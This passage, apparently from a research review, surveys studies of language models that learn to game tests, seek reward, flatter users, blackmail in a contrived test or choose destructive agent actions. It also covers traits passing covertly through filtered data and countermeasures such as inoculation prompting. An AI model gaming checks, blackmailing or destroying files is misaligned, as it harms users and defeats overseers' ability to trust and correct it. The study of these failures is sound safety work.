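*Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler model, led to the same hypothesis and shows what it depends on. Its simulations start with a small chance that the AI reasons about its reward in each task. This reasoning takes over if it brings a higher score on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The rarer it is at the start, the more tasks are needed before it takes over. The simulations also assume that getting better at a task directly does nothing to improve the reward-seeking approach, an assumption *Physics of RL* calls probably unrealistic.

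Evidence from real models conflicts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. It used invented documents to convince each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with public versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

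Yudelson and Ivanov's models fit the prediction only partly. They sought rewards more often after training, but mainly where the scoring was obvious or the task resembled their training. A general drive to maximise reward should have produced a more even increase. The training may have been too short or too narrow for such a drive to develop. If the prediction is right, the wide variety of training tasks should favour reward-seeking over task-specific tricks. But the prediction gives no reason to expect the fantasies of domination that Betley and colleagues found.

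### A character inside the model

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's internal activity to find out why training on insecure code can lead a model to give advice about robbing banks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers can often tell what it represents from the texts that activate it most.

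Their method had three steps. They recorded how active each of 2.1 million features was on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen strongly. They then changed these features artificially, replacing the model's internal activity h with

h + αd,

where d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change. Finally, they kept the 10 features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned versions behave better.

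The strongest of these features, which the researchers call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Several others respond to sarcasm and satirical bad advice. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes named such a character themselves. One version of o3-mini referred to a "bad boy persona" in its chain of thought.

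Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters, including malicious ones, from the text it first trains on. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening that character reduces the loss when the model trains on such code. This would also make the model more likely to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as robbery and dictatorship.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 10,000 that the writer is malicious rather than an ordinary helper, and a malicious writer is three times as likely to produce each flawed answer. Ten examples multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, making the malicious writer almost six times as likely as the ordinary helper. If the user asked for insecure code for a lesson, an ordinary helper would be just as likely to provide it, so the examples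 would not change the odds. Fine-tuning does not literally calculate such odds, but the comparison may explain why the lesson control was harmless and why some developers tell a model during training that cheating is allowed, a method known as inoculation prompting.

A model trained to cheat on software tests may learn to act like a coding assistant that games its tests, rather than like a villain. Text from recent years includes many accounts of such assistants, and rewriting a test fits that character at least as well as it fits a villain. Another commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested this as a reason why newer models become cheaters without becoming evil. The commenter thought it might apply to Kimi but probably not to GPT-OSS.

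The evidence from models' internal features is less clear for cheating than for bad advice. The toxic persona feature was more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on coding cheats than in an honest version, but less active than in the broadly misaligned versions. Adding this feature to GPT-4o increased sabotage of oversight and false claims about impossible facts. It didn't increase false claims about using tools, but adding a separate feature linked to deception did. Dishonesty may therefore spread from cheating through different features from those linked to open malice.

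A single persona doesn't fully explain even the effects of training on bad advice. Models trained on different subjects misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's full pattern. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Steering shows that a feature can cause misalignment, but it doesn't rule out other ways that fine-tuning could cause it. The researchers also knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that reliably produced it. Finding an unknown disposition after months of mixed training would be much harder.

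Soubki and colleagues studied such features during reinforcement learning by training a model on school mathematics for 20 steps and adjusting only the layers after the one where they measured the features. The features of any given text therefore stayed the same, and their average could change only because some texts became more common. The selection equation tracked these changes accurately. Researchers could use the same method to check whether successful cheats activate a toxic persona more than honest failures do. If they don't, selection alone would not strengthen that persona, however often the model cheats.

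The feature can also give early warning of misalignment. In the mixtures of good and bad data, Wang and colleagues saw it rise when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The broad misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 more training steps on correct health advice, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time, though it was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code.

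## Does removing the bad examples remove what they teach?

A few steps of training on correct advice reversed most of the open misalignment in Wang and colleagues' model. Developers would prefer to prevent misalignment, so they often search the training data for misconduct, delete what they find and train on the rest.

In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated once Khalifa and colleagues had removed the cheating transcripts from its training data. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a more general reason to hope that filtering can work. A developer training a strong model for the first time has to use whatever data and tasks work best. Afterward, the developer can use that model to produce transcripts cheaply on any tasks. The developer can pick tasks that show the important skills, remove transcripts with problems and train a student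 model on the rest. Ideally, the student learns the skills without the inclination to misuse them.

Filtering can fail in three ways. The filter may miss bad examples, the examples it keeps may contain traces of the misconduct, and removing examples may change the mix of data in a way that itself teaches the student something.

### Missed examples

Most misconduct is harder to detect than an edited test file, so real filters miss some of it. The effect of the missed examples depends on the training that follows.

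In the earlier self-training example, cheats always pass the test and honest attempts pass 30% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/0.3. A filter that catches 90% of the cheats before the first round divides the starting odds by ten. That delays the spread of cheating by

ln 10 / ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.9 rounds.

Running the same filter in every round works much better. A cheat then enters the training data 10% of the time and an honest attempt 30% of the time, so the odds of cheating fall to a third each round. In general, cheating declines only if

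m × p_c < p_h,

where m is the share of cheats that the filter misses, and p_c and p_h are again the pass rates of cheats and honest attempts. On hard problems, where honest attempts might pass only 5% of the time, the same filter would let the odds of cheating double each round. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a filter's accuracy alone doesn't tell a developer whether it is good enough.

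### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

In 2025, researchers tested a filter that removed every cheating answer. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, short programming problems with a few tests, one of which expected a wrong result. A program could pass every test only by special-casing, which means returning the wrong result for that input. In the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the task, the researchers told the model to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution". With this prompt, the model cheated 28% of the time.

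The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and used another language model as a judge to select the honest ones. They then checked these by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 answers, all with honest code. They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the original instruction, and it cheated less than before. They trained another copy on the same answers without the instruction, and it cheated significantly more than the untrained model on new problems of the same kind. The researchers had first seen this effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge to identify the cheats.

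The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. This reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the retained answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. For example, one test expected the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. The model wrote that it could build a "conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", then returned the true minimum. The filter accepted this answer because the code didn't special-case the test. Such reasoning follows instructions when the prompt asks for special-casing, but training on it without that prompt teaches the model to consider cheating when nobody has suggested it.

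The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the instruction. GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did when trained on the same answers with the instruction.

Two opposing effects could explain these results. If a model cheats only after considering it,

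P(cheats) = P(considers it) × P(cheats | considers it).

The reasoning in the data makes a model consider cheating more often, and the honest code makes it less likely to cheat once it has considered it. With invented numbers, a model that considers cheating on 10% of problems and cheats on half of those has a cheating rate of 5%. If training makes it consider cheating on 50% of problems and cheat on 20% of those, the rate rises to 10%. A model that starts by considering cheating on 90% of problems and cheats on 80% of those has a rate of 72%. Training can hardly make this model consider cheating more often, so if the 80% falls to 40%, its cheating rate drops to 36%.

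The researchers did not run the important test of training a model on the code alone, without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, the honest programs themselves would have to carry some signal. The experiment covers only one type of task, and the researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. Their change of prompt is an example of recontextualization, which can reduce misconduct when the prompt is changed in the opposite direction.

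### A preference hidden in numbers

A stricter filter that also removes suspicious reasoning might still miss some of what the bad examples teach. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a trait from data in which neither people nor models can detect any sign of it.

In the main experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named owls much more often than before fine-tuning. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt, did not show this increase.

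The same thing happened with misconduct. A teacher misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Language models asked to find the hidden traits in the data could not do so reliably, and the researchers found nothing when they read many examples themselves.

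The teacher and student usually had to come from the same base model. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The study's 2026 *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore states the condition as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

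Cloud and colleagues support this condition with a theorem about a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher had. A simplified version shows the idea. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after a small change that gave it the trait. For any input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that shows how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

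Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Training on lists of numbers can move the student towards the weights that produce a preference for owls. If the two models start from different weights, the student's J doesn't match the teacher's and the argument fails.

The theorem covers only one small training step, and it does not show how far the student moves or that the trait is part of what it picks up. The simplified version also assumes that the student is trained to match all of the teacher's output, whereas a filter discards some of it. However, Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without training on any images of digits or on the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

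Skills, like inclinations, can pass to a student even after filtering. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy and then answered ordinary instructions. The researchers removed prompts and answers that contained words related to letter counting or spelling. A student from the same base model, trained on the remaining data, still got better at counting letters, though it remained far below the teacher's level.

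### The dispute over LoRA

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued in June 2026 that the effect came from one training method. LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds a product of two smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The rank r limits how many independent directions the update can use, and α sets its scale. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named cats 9.5% of the time. After training, the rate was 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8, 12.3% at rank 32 and 1.4% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights directly, did not transmit the preference.

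The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. One student model was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored owls, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. When tested with the same prompt, it named owls 21.4% of the time. With no system prompt it did so 1.0% of the time, and with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, 1.6%. The untrained model's rate was 1.3%. For two other animals, switching on the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect.

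Feng, Springer and colleagues corrected part of this account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026). Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly.

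Their explanation is that a student can fit the lists by memorising them or by making one simple change that accounts for many of them, such as adopting the teacher's preference. A low rank and a larger number of examples both make memorising harder. Repeating a small set does not have the same effect. Higher-rank students that trained 40 times on 10,000 examples still picked up less of the preference than those that trained twice on 25,800. Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each case, so their figures show what can happen rather than what a typical developer would see.

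Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found the effect under full fine-tuning, in the small model Pythia-160M. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some of these gains were much larger, but the strongest often came after long training that also damaged the model's general use of language.

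| Claim | Where the evidence stands |
|---|---|
| Traits can pass through data with no visible sign of them | Cloud and colleagues, Nief and colleagues, Feng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues all observed it |
| The effect needs LoRA | False, although LoRA at low ranks transmits more from the same data |
| Teacher and student need the same base model | Too strong, although transfer through numbers is usually much weaker without it |
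| The prompt in use must resemble the prompt in training | Still standing for Qwen, because Feng and colleagues tested only with the matching prompt |

The original claim and the criticism are both partly right. The effect is real, but the same data can have almost no influence in one training set-up and a strong influence in another. A developer who finds no hidden trait in a student model trained in one set-up therefore can't conclude that the data are clean.

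A trait may also be called "hidden" only because no single example reveals it. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They then replaced every number in another set of lists with a random draw from those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. In Pythia models, these lists still transmitted 40–92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own lists did, compared with only 5–36% in four models from the OLMo family. For Pythia, a count over the whole dataset would have revealed much of the signal that no filter could find by reading one list at a time.

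Researchers disagree about whether keeping the student close to its original version would help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a penalty on drift from the base model, strongest early in training, greatly reduced the transmission of traits. Feng and colleagues found that penalties made transmission stronger, but in their experiments with numbers, the penalties limited the size of the weight changes, while the first paper's penalty limited changes in the model's output probabilities. The timing of the penalties also differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that a penalty will reduce transmission.

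### An agent that deletes files

Most of these experiments transmit harmless traits, such as a love of owls. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied unsafe behavior in AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. They trained a teacher, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right action. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for tasks that did not call for deletion, such as reading files or preparing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including forms of "delete", "remove", "wipe" and "clean". They trained a fresh copy of the model on the remaining plans.

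The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The agent could delete or terminate something, or it could archive a file, suspend an account or flag a case for review. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Earlier coverage of this work cites a larger effect from a test with only 20 tasks.

Some of the increase was unrelated to the teacher's habit. Dang and colleagues trained one control student on plans from a teacher that had learned random harmless tasks. For a second, format-matched control, the teacher learned the same 150 tasks, but with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. They also ran a version of the experiment with working tools, so that agents could investigate before they acted and could destroy something.

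| Model | Destructive action first, plan only | Destructive action first, working tools | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The teachers wrote brief plans that went straight to one action. Dang and colleagues think the control students learned to do the same, which sometimes led them to choose a destructive action. When agents could investigate first, both control students began with a destructive action only slightly more often than the untrained model. The student of the deletion-biased teacher still did so 20 percentage points more often than the format-matched control, and that gap is the best measure of what the teacher's deletion habit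 contributed.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 35.5% is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, which scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The second run scored barely above the format-matched control's 6.9%. Larger models showed the effect too. At 14 billion parameters the rate was 33.1%, against 3.8% for the untrained model, and at 32 billion it was 22.8%, against 6.6%. When a Llama teacher trained Qwen students, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students fell to 3.6%.

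Bad examples missed by the keyword filter don't explain the result. Dang and colleagues had another language model read the 1,200 plans and look for any hint of destruction. It removed one plan, which used a tool called "purge_records". Students trained on the remaining plans averaged 41.8%, no lower than before. The seed whose data had contained that plan rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Removing one bad example is unlikely to make a student worse, so this increase mainly shows how much the results vary by chance.

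Copying the teacher's visible choices doesn't explain the student's deletion habit either. After filtering, the deletion-biased teacher's plans used less drastic tools than the format-matched teacher's plans for the same tasks, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious. Dang and colleagues could not find what passed the habit to the student.

The students adopted the teacher's default when the instructions left the choice open, but they mostly still followed explicit rules. When a prompt forbade destruction, for example because an account was under a legal hold, they chose a destructive action in 0–3% of trials in every condition but one, where the rate was 14.1%.

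### How the filter changes the record

The deletion-biased teacher often wrote destructive plans even for safe tasks, so the filter discarded many of them. In the three runs, it kept 64, 245 and 127 of 400 plans, compared with at least 397 for either control. Some kinds of task disappeared entirely, and only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 different prompts remained.

Filtering out bad answers also changes the mix of tasks in the training data. Suppose the teacher attempts 100 tasks about tidying up old data and 100 about writing reports, and deletes something in 90 of the tidying tasks and 10 of the report tasks. If the filter removes every example with a deletion, 10 tidying tasks and 90 report tasks remain. The student then trains on only 10 examples of tidying up without deleting anything, which are the examples it needs most.

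In Dang and colleagues' runs, students tended to be more destructive when the filter kept less of the data. This pattern appeared in eight of ten conditions, with an average rank correlation of −0.55, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). The strength of the teacher's habit could also explain it, since the filter would remove more plans from a teacher with a stronger habit, and that teacher might pass on more of the habit in some other way. With the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the habit passed to the student even though the filter kept most of the data, so heavy filtering isn't necessary for the habit to pass on.

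Selection can be enough by itself, however. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* introduced logit-linear selection, which transmits a trait without any text from a biased teacher. It starts with an existing dataset of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A model scores every pair by

w = log[π(r⁺ | p, s) / π(r⁻ | p, s)] − log[π(r⁺ | p) / π(r⁻ | p)],

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt p, and s is a system prompt that describes the trait. If the preferred answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the system prompt and six times as likely with it, w is ln 3, or about 1.1. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores, and a student trains to favour the preferred answers.

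*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this method to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to transmit either misalignment or sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. Several student models showed more of the chosen trait after training on the selected pairs than after training on a random subset. Every pair came from the original dataset, so checking for invented material would have found nothing. This is an extreme case, because the selection aimed to transmit a trait and kept only 3% of the data. An ordinary safety filter has a different aim and usually keeps far more. But developers often use a language model as the filter, and these results show that a biased one could influence the student just by choosing which examples to keep.

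### Deleting examples or replacing them

If deleting bad examples leaves a gap, replacing them with good ones might work better. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports such a case in a version of Google's Gemini trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The model was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and both traits came largely from the model that had written its training answers. The researchers traced each trait to a small set of prompts. Having a different model answer those prompts removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not.

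A replication with open models measured the difference. The teacher, from Google's Gemma family, blackmailed someone in nearly every run of the test. The student, from Nvidia's Nemotron family, did so in about 5% of runs before training and 26% after training on the teacher's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26%. When another model with little tendency to blackmail answered those prompts instead, the rate fell to 9%. Because the teacher and student came from different families, the kind of signal that needs a shared base model probably contributed little.

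One explanation is that a student model with no examples of a situation applies what it learned from the same teacher in other situations, whereas a replacement answer shows it directly what to do. If the unlawful stops were deleted from police records, a model trained on the remaining records would have no examples of officers encountering people they had no grounds to suspect. To learn what the law requires in those encounters, it would need records of officers letting such people walk on.

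### How to test a filter

Filtering prevents a student from directly imitating the removed examples. That may be enough when explicit cheats are the main source of the problem, as in Countdown-Code. Its teacher and student came from different model families, so hidden signals should have been weak, and the teacher cheated so rarely that the filter hardly changed the mix of puzzles. In contrast, the student models in Dang and colleagues' study shared a base model with a teacher that had a strong habit, and the filter removed up to 84% of the data.

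To claim that a filter works, a developer needs to know what would have happened without it, and why. Different comparisons provide different parts of the answer.

| Comparison student trains on | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The same record without filtering | How much the filter helped |
| The record after deleting the same number of examples at random | The effect of having less data |
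| A clean teacher's answers to the prompts that survived the filter | The effect of the filter's choice of tasks |
| Answers from a clean teacher trained in the same format | The effect of style and of fine-tuning itself |

Dang and colleagues made the last of these comparisons but not the first, so their study shows that a habit survived filtering but not how much the filter reduced it. Training a student from a different base model can also help show whether the remaining signal depends on the student and teacher sharing an origin. In the experiment with GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, other models also cheated more without the instruction than with it, so the effect was not purely subliminal.

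The control without any trait matters because fine-tuning on neutral data can also change how often a model shows a trait, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found. In that study, traits also rose sharply and then fell during training, so a single test at the end can miss them. Several seeds are necessary because results in Dang and colleagues' runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Tests should include the prompt used in training, since Nief and colleagues' student seemed to show a preference for owls only with that prompt.

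Testing only for the trait that the filter targeted can miss other traits the student picks up. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teacher models preferences for particular colours, animals and cities, and measured how much more likely each possible answer became in the student. In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald. If misconduct spreads in a similar way, a developer who filters out examples of edited tests should also check whether the student special-cases its answers or falsely reports success.

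Finally, the tests need to continue through any later training. In Countdown-Code, the filtered and unfiltered records would have looked equally safe to anyone who stopped testing before reinforcement learning began.

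## Does telling the model that the misconduct was allowed change what it learns?

Developers can keep the bad examples in the training data and change the prompts that go with them, instead of filtering the examples out. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction that requests or permits the misconduct, and developers leave that instruction out once the model is in use. Two groups developed the idea independently and published it on the same day in October 2025, both in papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used smaller open models.

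### One cheat, two prompts

Wichers and colleagues created a dataset of cheating solutions to simple Python problems. One problem is to write a function that returns the first element of each sublist. It comes with one test, in which the lists [1, 2] and [3] should produce [1, 3]. An honest program takes the first element of each sublist, while a cheating program ignores its input and always returns [1, 3].

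Ordinary fine-tuning pairs the problem with the cheating answer, and the model learns to cheat. Inoculation keeps the same answer and the usual training loss, but adds a sentence to the prompt asking for a program that passes the test shown and gives wrong results for everything else. After training, the researchers gave the model new problems without the added sentence and checked its programs against two more tests it had not seen.

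The inoculated Qwen2-7B cheated less and solved more problems than the model with ordinary fine-tuning. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it solved more than it had before training, although every answer in the data was a cheat. The researchers think it still learned Python syntax and how to respond to a request. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse.

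### Why an instruction might help

When the prompt doesn't ask for a cheat, something about the writer has to account for it. When the prompt does ask, the request is explanation enough. Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the writer has a bad character, and that bad characters cheat 90% of the time and good ones 1% of the time. After one cheat, the chance that the writer is bad is

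(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48.

If permission makes good and bad characters equally likely to cheat, the chance that the character is bad stays at 1%, however many cheats follow. But permission has to account for almost all of the cheating. If good characters cheat 80% of the time with permission and bad ones 90%, a single cheat barely changes the estimate, but about 39 cheats raise it to 50%.

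Gradient training is not Bayesian inference, and its result depends on details such as step size and training length. Both groups therefore also explain inoculation in terms of training pressure. In a simple choice between cheating and not cheating, the push towards cheating is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability of cheating. If an instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so the push is about a tenth as strong.

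Wichers and colleagues sketch what this implies for the finished model. Let b be how often the model misbehaves with a neutral prompt before training, e how often it does so with the instruction, and d how often the data show the misconduct. After inoculated training, the rate with a neutral prompt is roughly

b + k(d − e),

where k is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. With invented values of b = 5%, d = 100% and k = 0.8, an instruction that elicits the misconduct 90% of the time leaves a rate of 13%. One that elicits it 20% of the time leaves 69%.

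Instructions that elicit a skill during training can also keep the model from learning that skill. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, with an instruction to be brief, and the model became playful but not brief. When the answers were empathetic and playful and the instruction asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait, because asking for playfulness also makes answers more empathetic. A good inoculation prompt therefore elicits the misconduct while eliciting as little as possible of the skills developers want to keep.

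The formula predicts that instructions that elicit more misconduct before training will inoculate better. That held in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made Qwen2-7B cheat before training, yet they still worked as inoculations, which the formula would not predict. The researchers note that this model had not been trained to follow instructions, which explains why it didn't cheat on request but not why the inoculation worked.

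The effect of telling a model that misconduct was allowed also depends on what it already associates with the words. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when a prompt called it Alice and Spanish when a prompt called it Bob. They then trained it further on German answers. When those answers came with the prompt "You are Alice", the model still spoke Spanish when called Bob. Without the first stage of training, further training with the same prompt led the model to speak German when called Bob. A driving model trained only on video would have no such associations, so a sentence permitting rolling stops would be meaningless to it.

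### What inoculation blocks

Besides the coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues tested three records that combine something useful with something unwanted.

| Model | What the record contained | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating | The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the false pattern had cost |
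| Gemma 2B | Arithmetic answers that praised users, who were always right | Most prompts stating that the user was correct made the model agree less with wrong users |
| Qwen2-7B | 24,000 replies from an online debating forum, chosen for being persuasive and toxic | Four of five prompts lowered toxicity below that of a model that only received a safety instruction in use |

To study broader effects, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code of Betley and colleagues and on the harmless cheats of Taylor and colleagues, adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed that prompt, emergent misalignment almost disappeared, but the models still wrote insecure code and cheated at low-stakes tasks like those in the data. The models hard-coded answers to more realistic programming problems much less often.

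These models still learned the rule they practised, but little of the general disposition. In the Python experiment, where the instruction described the cheat itself, the models cheated less. The wording of the instruction therefore seems to determine which of the possible lessons the model fails to learn.

The "evil assistant" prompt also shows that "permission" is too narrow a term for this effect, because the prompt describes the assistant as evil without permitting anything. That description applies only to conversations that begin with the prompt. In the Bayesian picture, the examples therefore provide no evidence about the assistant's character in other conversations.

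A result on subliminal learning fits neither account well. GPT-4.1 named owls as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training on lists of numbers generated by a model that favoured owls, and 25% of the time afterwards. Adding a prompt about loving owls during training prevented the increase. A prompt about hating owls also prevented it, but one about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the numbers had only made the word "owl" more prominent.

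Later work gives clearer figures for emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation lowered it from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's experiment with reinforcement learning on production coding tasks. Anthropic has also begun to use the method in training its Claude models.

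### Recontextualization

The two groups tested inoculation on a fixed set of training data. When a model produces its own training data, developers can use one prompt to generate the answers and another to train on them. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) have the model write its answers under a prompt that discourages misconduct, score the answers as usual, and then train the model as though it had written them under a prompt that permits misconduct.

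This example shows why the two prompts should differ. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of attempts when the prompt discourages cheating, 20% when the prompt is neutral and 60% when it permits cheating. As in the earlier example of self-training, attempts that cheat always pass the check and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. Training moves the model from the rate in the third column towards the share in the fourth.

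| Prompt for writing | Prompt for training | Cheating under the training prompt, before training | Cheats among the answers that pass | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 20% | 45% | More cheating |
| Discouraging | Discouraging | 5% | 15% | More cheating |
| Permitting | Permitting | 60% | 83% | More cheating |
| Neutral | Permitting | 60% | 45% | Less cheating |
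| Discouraging | Permitting | 60% | 15% | Much less cheating |
| Permitting | Neutral | 20% | 83% | Much more cheating |

Azarbal and colleagues observed the same pattern in their first experiment. Whenever they used the same prompt for writing and training, the model learned to game its score, whether the prompt encouraged this, discouraged it or was neutral. Gaming decreased only when the training prompt was more permissive than the writing prompt.

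The training in the last row of the table made GPT-4o-mini cheat more, even though the training answers contained only honest code. This is probably because the reasoning before the code still mentioned cheating as an option.

The researchers tested four flawed scoring methods.

- The score measured a crude criterion that the user had announced, such as the use of certain keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request and trained on the best-scoring ones. Ordinary training increased gaming, while recontextualization reduced it below its starting level.
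- The score counted how many of three tests a program passed, and one of the tests was wrong. Ordinary training increased special-casing. The best results came from discouraging it during writing and encouraging it during training.
- The model could overwrite the function that evaluated its code. Recontextualization prevented it from learning to do so.
- The score rewarded both quality and flattery. After three rounds, Qwen3-8B gave answers as good as those from ordinary training, with less flattery.

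In the first of these, a general instruction to overfit the evaluation criteria worked better than a description of the particular cheat. That would be useful because developers often don't know in advance which cheats a model will find.

One drawback of the method is that training on answers that disregard their prompt can teach a model to disregard prompts. In the flattery experiment, scores on a test of following precise instructions fell from 60.1% before training to 57.6% after ordinary training and about 55.5% after recontextualization. It also became harder to get the models to misbehave on request, which is usually welcome but can hinder someone debugging a test.

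Recontextualization can also work less well than ordinary training when the score is reliable. In an early experiment with a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced a model's deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization reduced it only to 6.0%. Recontextualization had seemed to work well with a weaker detector, but the researchers later found that random prompts worked about as well. Changing the prompt had caused the training algorithm to ignore many of the answers, which limited how much the model learned overall. The four experiments in the final paper don't include the lie detector.

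### Misconduct behind a trigger

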